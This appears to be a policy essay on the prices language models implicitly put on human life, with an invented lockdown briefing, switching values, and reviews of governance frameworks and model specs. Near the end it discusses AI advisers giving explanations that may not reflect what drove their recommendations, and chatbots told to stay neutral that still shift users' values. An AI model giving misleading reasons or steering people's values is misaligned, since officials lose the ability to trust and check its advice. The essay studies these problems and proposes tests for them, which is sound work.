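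Support should fall as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed this test in the first round, voting yes all 600 times for a household on $75,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time when the tax was $3,000. Support did fall with the newest models, to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

A larger benefit should also be worth at least as much as a smaller one it includes. In five of eight comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued cleaning a whole region less than cleaning the local area inside it. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every such comparison the researchers could score.

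The newest models passed, but their values were still not close to people's. People would pay an average of $316 a year for a modest improvement near home, while Sonnet 5's votes implied $1,155 and Terra's implied $1,623. Across all the policies, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times the human ones, and Terra's about six times. Both models' values also rose at least in proportion to income, whereas surveys usually find that people's values for such goods rise much more slowly. If the same were true of lives, these models would value the safety of the rich above that of the poor by a wider margin than people do.

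Different ways of asking about the same value should also produce matching answers, a requirement called convergent validity. Haiku voted yes at $3,000, but when asked for the most a household with a higher income should pay, it gave median answers from $575 to $1,650. Letting it reason before naming a sum nearly tripled its answers. Both discrepancies violate convergent validity, as does GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities, which appears on one scale but not the other.

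The framework gives a list of questions for anyone who wants to measure the price a model puts on life:

| Test | Question for a price on life |
|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the question state clearly who is at risk, who pays, and what happens otherwise? |
| Theoretical validity | Does support fall as the cost rises, and grow with the number of lives saved? |
| Convergent validity | Do votes, ratings and direct requests for a figure imply similar prices? |
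| Reliability | Does the price survive repetition, rewording and a new version of the model? |
| Criterion validity | Does the model act on the same price when it carries out a task? |
| Incentive compatibility | Does the price stay the same when the user hints at a preferred answer? |
| Consequentiality | Does the price stay the same when the model is told that ministers will act on it? |

An official could apply several of these tests to an invented measure that prevents 1,000 deaths. If a model recommends the measure up to a cost of £2 billion but no higher, the implied price is £2 million per death prevented. If the measure prevents 2,000 deaths, the limit should rise, and it should be close to £4 billion if the model puts the same price on preventing each death.

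Alexander and Kling stress that passing such tests shows that a model is coherent, not that it is correct. A model could pass by always recommending a fixed share of household income, without weighing anything. A coherent model can also imply a price that voters would reject, so these tests can rule out a number but can't justify using it.

### The number a model puts into an analysis

None of these experiments had a model write a cost-benefit analysis in which it had to supply the value of a life. Exchange rates from forced choices are a poor guide to the value it would use. GPT-4o could favour Japanese lives in forced choices, advise treating all lives equally, and still use the American government's standard value of a statistical life, because official guidance is the obvious source for that figure.

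Researchers could run a simple, direct test by asking a model to evaluate the same lockdown many times, changing only the country, the department and whether the model can search for documents. They would record the monetary value it placed on life, where that value came from and whether the final summary stated the value. In Britain alone, the model could find an official basis for anything from £30,000 to £70,000 per QALY, depending on the year and the department.

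They should then compare that figure with the model's own advice. Suppose the model that would recommend spending up to £2 billion to prevent 1,000 deaths writes an analysis that values a QALY at £60,000 and counts ten QALYs for each death prevented. The analysis would value preventing those deaths at £600 million. If a measure that prevented them cost £1 billion, the model would advise an official to adopt it, but its analysis would show a net loss of £400 million.

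## How an AI adviser can make its value choices visible

When an AI adviser recommends a measure that fails its own cost-benefit analysis, ministers need to see the value behind both the recommendation and the analysis. In an invented example, a new virus is spreading in a country of 100 million people, and ministers ask an AI adviser whether to close shops, restaurants and schools for six weeks. Compared with voluntary distancing, the closure would cost $150 billion in lost output and prevent 50,000 deaths. Each death prevented would save ten years of life, or eight quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). To keep the arithmetic simple, later years count as much as earlier ones.

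The country has no single official way to value these deaths. Its transport ministry uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. Some of the country's economists spread that sum over 40 years, which gives $250,000 per life-year. Its health service pays up to $40,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY).

| Rule | Value per death prevented | Total benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
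| $10 million per death | $10 million | $500 billion | +$350 billion |
| $250,000 per life-year | $2.5 million | $125 billion | −$25 billion |
| $40,000 per QALY | $320,000 | $16 billion | −$134 billion |

An adviser that uses only one of these rules can answer in one sentence, either "The closure brings a net benefit of $350 billion" or "The closure brings a net loss of $134 billion". The arithmetic is correct in both, but a minister who receives only one cannot tell that a different rule would have produced the other.

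### What the briefing should report

A better answer is still short enough for the top of a page:

> Compared with voluntary distancing, closing for six weeks would cost about $150 billion and prevent about 50,000 deaths. Closing is worth the cost if preventing a death is worth more than $3 million, which is for ministers to decide. The transport ministry's value of $10 million per death prevented gives a net gain of $350 billion, and the health service's value of $40,000 per QALY gives a net loss of $134 billion. Neither result includes lost schooling or long illness.

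The rest of the briefing supplies the details:

| What to report | In the invented briefing |
|---|---|
| Comparison scenario | Voluntary distancing, for both deaths and costs |
| Rule used and its source | $10 million per death, from the transport ministry's guidance |
| Results under rival rules | −$25 billion at $250,000 per life-year; −$134 billion at $40,000 per QALY |
| Switching values | $3 million per death, $300,000 per life-year or $375,000 per QALY |
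| Effects without a price | Six weeks of school for 10 million pupils, 500,000 cases of long illness avoided, loneliness, lost liberty |
| Who gains and who loses | People over 65 gain most of the protection; the poorest fifth of households bear $50 billion of the cost |
| Choices for elected officials | The value of a death or a life-year, whether age matters, how to weigh poor households' losses, and what the unpriced effects are worth |

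The three switching values express the same threshold in different units. All three are worth printing because a price per life-year, unlike a price per death, draws attention to the victims' ages.

An effect without a price can also have a switching value. At $10 million per death, the closure's benefits exceed its costs by $350 billion, so lost schooling alone would reverse the result only if six weeks of school were worth more than $35,000 per pupil. At $250,000 per life-year, the costs exceed the benefits by $25 billion, and avoiding long illness would make up the difference if each case avoided were worth $50,000. These figures show how large a disagreement about the value of school or health would have to be to change the result, but they don't establish what either is worth.

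The switching value can also depend on who bears the costs. If ministers count each dollar lost by the poorest fifth as two, a crude version of the income weights some economists use, the cost rises to $200 billion and the switching value to $4 million per death.

The adviser should list uncertain facts separately from value choices, because ministers should get to choose only the values. A minister who likes the closure has no more right to raise the estimate of deaths prevented to 70,000 than to change the size of the population.

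### The modelling manifesto

*Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest earlier statement of these ideas, though it predates the use of language models in government. It is a manifesto for mathematical modelling, written during the first months of the pandemic. It asks modellers to test their assumptions, avoid needless complexity, admit the interests and values behind a model, consider the harm a number can do, and acknowledge what they don't know. Its 22 signatories thought the VSL might have a place in public health but could give "a questionable appearance of rigour" and so disguise political decisions as technical ones.

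Their most specific demand is that modellers vary all the uncertain inputs at once, not one at a time. Suppose that in the invented case the closure could prevent anywhere from 30,000 to 70,000 deaths and cost anywhere from $100 billion to $200 billion:

| What varies | Switching value per death |
|---|---|
| Deaths only | $2.1 million to $5.0 million |
| Cost only | $2.0 million to $4.0 million |
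| Both | $1.4 million to $6.7 million |

Varying both the value placed on a life and the uncertain facts about the virus gives a much wider range of results than varying either alone. It also shows when better data could change the verdict. Across the whole range of facts, the closure passes at $10 million per death and fails at $40,000 per QALY, so no study of the virus with findings inside that range would change either verdict. The verdict depends on the facts still in doubt only under the life-year rule, at $2.5 million per death.

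In Britain in 2020, too, the value that economists chose for a QALY mattered more than the uncertainty that modellers measured. Saltelli and colleagues complain that Imperial College's figure of 510,000 British deaths looked more precise than it was, since the modellers' own limited test gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000. But using either end of that range doesn't change the results in the case most favourable to lockdown that Miles and his colleagues considered, where lockdown is a loss at £30,000 per QALY and a gain at £60,000.

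The manifesto also asks modellers to involve the people affected and to describe several reasonable sets of assumptions in plain language. The one-line answer clearly fails that standard. The manifesto does not specify which rival values count as reasonable, how many to show or who decides. It relies on social norms for enforcement, and its signatories concede that similar guidelines for infectious-disease models "have not been widely adopted".

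### Rules for officials who use language models

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) is written for policymakers, and its acronym stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under these principles, officials should choose the model and its data deliberately instead of accepting a supplier's defaults, and remain able to do the work without the model. They should check its output against original sources, look for groups and perspectives that it under-represents, and disclose where and how they used it. A named person must answer for each decision the model contributed to. Officials should disclose more as the model's role moves from polishing language to supplying substance.

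These rules are sensible, and some would help catch real errors. An official who checked the $10 million against the transport ministry's guidance would notice if the model had made it up. But the one-line answer could still comply with nearly all the rules. A department could publish "net benefit of $350 billion", add that a language model had helped to calculate it, and name the official who had verified the arithmetic, without telling readers about the $40,000 per QALY. Fourie and colleagues ask for disclosure of the tool, but the verdict here depends on the valuation rule, which officials could hide just as easily without using AI. The fairness principle comes closest to requiring disclosure of that rule, if officials read "perspectives" to include rival views about what a life-year is worth.

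*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) goes further in disclosing values. It compares proposed AI laws by scoring their text on five goals, such as national security and civil rights. Each goal has weighted components. For example, testing requirements make up 25% of the safety score and whistleblower protection makes up 10%. The team states that value choices determine which goals to include, how to weight the components, and what to measure. It publishes its code so that users who disagree can substitute their own weights.

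The 24 experts the team interviewed, however, found the weights too abstract to criticise. They could say whether a component belonged on the list, but not whether it deserved 15% or 20%. If experts struggle with that, ministers will too, and a briefing that only prints its weights gives them little basis for judging those weights. A switching value is easier to debate. Many people would have a view on whether a country should give up $3 million of output to prevent one death, most likely of someone over 65, even if few could defend a particular weight for health against income.

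Carvão and colleagues also gave the same scoring instructions to six commercial language models. On the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which restrains large online platforms, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave 100 out of 100 for competition and 2.5 for industrial policy. The team's own tool gave 50.3 and 39.2. Part of that gap comes from the tool's method, which tends to bunch scores in the middle, and the team doesn't claim its scores are better. But the commercial models also differed from one another, although all had the same scoring weights, so publishing the weights doesn't make a model's scores predictable.

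The instrument measures what a proposal is about, not whether it would work or is worth having. Applied to the closure, it could show a strong emphasis on health, but the measurement would not include the 50,000 deaths or the $150 billion.

### What developers ask of their models

Companies that build language models publish documents about how the models should behave. OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a public framework. The latest version dates from October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

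Two of the Spec's five core values apply directly to the briefing. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an even more relevant passage, which says that a model undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement when it privately decides "what future society should choose". The model may raise considerations that the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what someone would eventually decide as a decision already made.

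That last rule applies to the experiments in which GPT-5.4 predicted how Americans choose between lives. Even a correct prediction that the public would accept $3 million per death would not mean that the public had accepted it.

The principles are too general, though, to settle whether a model should flag $10 million per death as a contested value or use it as a standard input, as an accountant uses the official tax rate. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. Users can also override some of the Spec's principles, so a ministry that asks for a single figure may well get one. There is a case for allowing this, since an elected government should be able to direct its tools, but the citizens who later read the figure didn't give that instruction.

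An earlier version of OpenAI's Spec embraced intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. This matters for the rows that people find offensive. A model that refused to calculate the closure's benefits under a rule that gives less weight to old people's deaths would protect nobody, and it would keep a minister from seeing how much a colleague's argument depended on that rule.

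According to Mowshowitz's comparison, Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for its Claude models, emphasizes character and virtue more and rules less. A model with good character might volunteer the rival values without being told to. But an auditor can check a briefing far more easily against a rule such as "state the switching value" than against a virtue. Governments that want the rule will probably have to write it into their own instructions and contracts.

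### Objections to showing several answers

Varying even a few assumptions produces many possible answers. Three values per death, three discount rates, two comparison scenarios, three estimates of deaths, two of costs and two ways of weighting income make 216 combinations. A table with 216 rows is too long for ministers to use in an emergency, and a minister who wanted to avoid a decision could use it as an excuse to delay while the virus spread.

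The remedy is to show only the choices that change the verdict. In the invented case, discounting later years at 3% doesn't change the result at $10 million per death, and at $40,000 per QALY it only makes the loss larger. Under the life-year rule, it turns a loss of $25 billion into a gain of about $35 billion, because each discounted year is then worth $433,000. The adviser should therefore include a sentence on the discount rate for anyone who favours counting life-years, and can put the rest in an annex. Boris Johnson complained in the autumn of 2020 about having no serious economic analysis, rather than too many versions of it.

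The objection that somebody has to choose the rows is harder to answer. All three rules in the briefing put a price on death and add up everyone's losses, so a minister who believes the state owes special protection to care home residents will find no row that reflects that belief. Counting how many rules the closure passes can also mislead. If the adviser adds results at $30,000, $50,000 and $60,000 per QALY, the closure fails under five rules out of six. If it adds VSLs of $8 million, $12 million and $14 million instead, the closure passes under four out of six. Either count would look persuasive in a summary, but neither is evidence for or against the closure. People may also favour the middle row of a table merely because it looks moderate.

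Carvão and colleagues accept that no framework is neutral and argue that what matters most is making its choices visible and open to challenge. They are right, but readers can't easily challenge a rule that the briefing doesn't state. Officials could set the rule for which values to include before anyone sees the results. For instance, they could include every value that a public body in the country already uses, plus any that the people affected ask for during consultation. The briefing could also give facts that matter to people who reject pricing lives, such as how many of the 50,000 live in care homes. The selection of values would still reflect a judgement, but the adviser could no longer adjust it to suit the answer.

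An official can quote whichever row is convenient. Saltelli and colleagues warn that political rivals often cite models to support plans they have already made, and say that politicians should not be allowed to "offload accountability to models of their choosing".

Disclosure can't prevent this, but it makes it riskier. If the full table is public, a journalist can ask the minister why preventing a death is worth $10 million in March when the same government turned down a cancer drug in February for costing more than $40,000 per QALY. The minister may have a good reply, since the drug comes out of a fixed health budget and the closure mostly doesn't, but would at least have to give it. This depends on publication, because a table that only the minister sees makes it easier to pick a convenient value. The British government has so far made no specific promise to publish economic advice in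 the next emergency.

A further worry, specific to AI, is that a model's explanation for recommending the closure may cite $10 million per death when something else produced the recommendation.

Officials can check an AI adviser's calculation without knowing what went on inside the model, because anyone can multiply 50,000 by $10 million. This is a strong reason to ask for a spreadsheet or a short program instead of a paragraph of reasoning. The model's stated reasons for its recommendation, or for earlier steps such as choosing which studies to read, may not be the real ones, but officials can test them by experiment. They could give the model the same briefing many times, changing only the value per death. The closure is justified only above $3 million per death, so if that value really drove the advice, the model should recommend closure at $4 million and reject it at $2 million. If it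 recommends closure at both, something else is driving the recommendation, whatever explanation the model gives. Officials could also swap the name of the party in power, which should not change the recommendation.

### How a conversation can shift the minister's own values

An adviser that recommends nothing may still influence the choice. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested this on 200 American adults. Each participant read three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city when their partner likes the city they live in now. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

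For the second dilemma only, three-quarters of the participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and never to recommend anything or settle the question. The other quarter read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

The questionnaire compares personal focus (values such as achievement and independence) with social focus (values such as security, tradition and care for others). On a scale from 1 to 6, people who talked with a model shifted towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than people who read the fixed text. This is a small to medium effect, similar to the effects of experiments designed to change people's values. The shift was in the same direction for all three models. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a model, the difference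 had almost disappeared.

A shift that fades within one task could still matter, because a minister who consults an adviser usually decides soon afterwards. Lockdowns also set people's own income and freedom against the protection of others, which is close to the contrast the questionnaire measures. Nobody has tested whether the effect carries over to such decisions. The participants were advising strangers about jobs and families, and Rahman and colleagues didn't score which option the participants recommended, so the shift in stated values may not have changed any advice. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than reading the text, so extra time to think could explain part of the difference.

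How highly participants rated a model did not predict how far their values moved, so the ratings could not be used to detect the influence. Rahman and colleagues conclude that "non-directive support can still be normatively directional". They also cite earlier work in which people who wrote with a biased AI assistant adopted its leanings even after being warned, so a label saying "this adviser may influence you" is unlikely to be enough.

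The researchers suggest that systems that ask people about their values should do so before the conversation, or again after a delay. A minister could read the fixed briefing, write down roughly what preventing a death is worth, and only then start asking the model questions. If the figure has changed an hour later, the minister can ask whether a new fact or argument explains the change. The fixed text isn't proven safe, because every group in the study encountered some AI during the second dilemma. But everyone in the cabinet can read the same text and opponents can check it afterwards, which ten private conversations would not allow.

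### Who should set the default value

One row of a briefing will supply the headline, no matter how many rows there are, and busy people will mostly accept it. The model will set that default unless someone else does.

Developers have no standing to decide what a country should give up to prevent a death, and they would be deciding for many countries at once. They can reasonably decide that their models should look up the official value, name its source and show the main alternatives. Consulting the public doesn't give them much more standing. In 2025 OpenAI asked members of the public to rank four possible answers to each of a set of prompts, then compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the Spec. This is a useful check on a chatbot's manners and fairness, but people who rank chatbot answers have not agreed to a price per life-year. OpenAI itself also points out that the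 Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the result depends partly on which model does the ranking.

Ministers have the authority and can act quickly, but a minister who sets the value during a crisis already knows which value produces the result they prefer. Parliaments are better at setting limits that should outlast a government, as the US Congress did when it barred agencies from valuing adults' deaths differently by age. But such limits are slow to change, and a legislature that had fixed the price of a life-year ten years ago might now be defending a figure that no evidence supports.

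Expert bodies can estimate both willingness to pay and what a health budget could otherwise buy, but they can't settle which of the two a lockdown decision should be based on. NICE needs a direction from the health secretary to change its threshold, which is roughly the right division between expert and political judgment.

Citizens' panels, in which a few dozen randomly chosen people study a question for several days, suit the disputes that surveys handle worst, such as whether age should matter. Members have time to hear from people such as a care home resident and a restaurant owner, and to change their minds. Their conclusions depend heavily on who frames the question and picks the witnesses, and a panel shouldn't make the final decision because voters can't remove it. Experts had trouble with abstract weights, which suggests asking a panel about whole outcomes, for example whether it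 would accept the closure at a cost of $150 billion, at $300 billion or at neither. Panels that use a language model to deliberate should also record their members' views beforehand, for the same reason that ministers should.

The most defensible arrangement gives each of these bodies the part it does well. Experts publish a range, a panel advises on age and similar disputes, and a minister chooses the default within limits set by parliament. The minister should sign and publish that choice before an emergency, with a date for review, and may depart from it later by stating the new value and the reason. This would stop anyone from choosing the default after seeing the result it produces, though it would not make the value correct.

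Britain currently has no such default for emergencies, because the Treasury does not intend its values for life and health to be used in them. An AI adviser there could still report the switching value, which is the sum at which the verdict would change. It should do the same for effects that no manual puts a price on, such as six weeks of lost school. It should leave the price itself blank, because an invented default is hard to remove once it appears in a spreadsheet.
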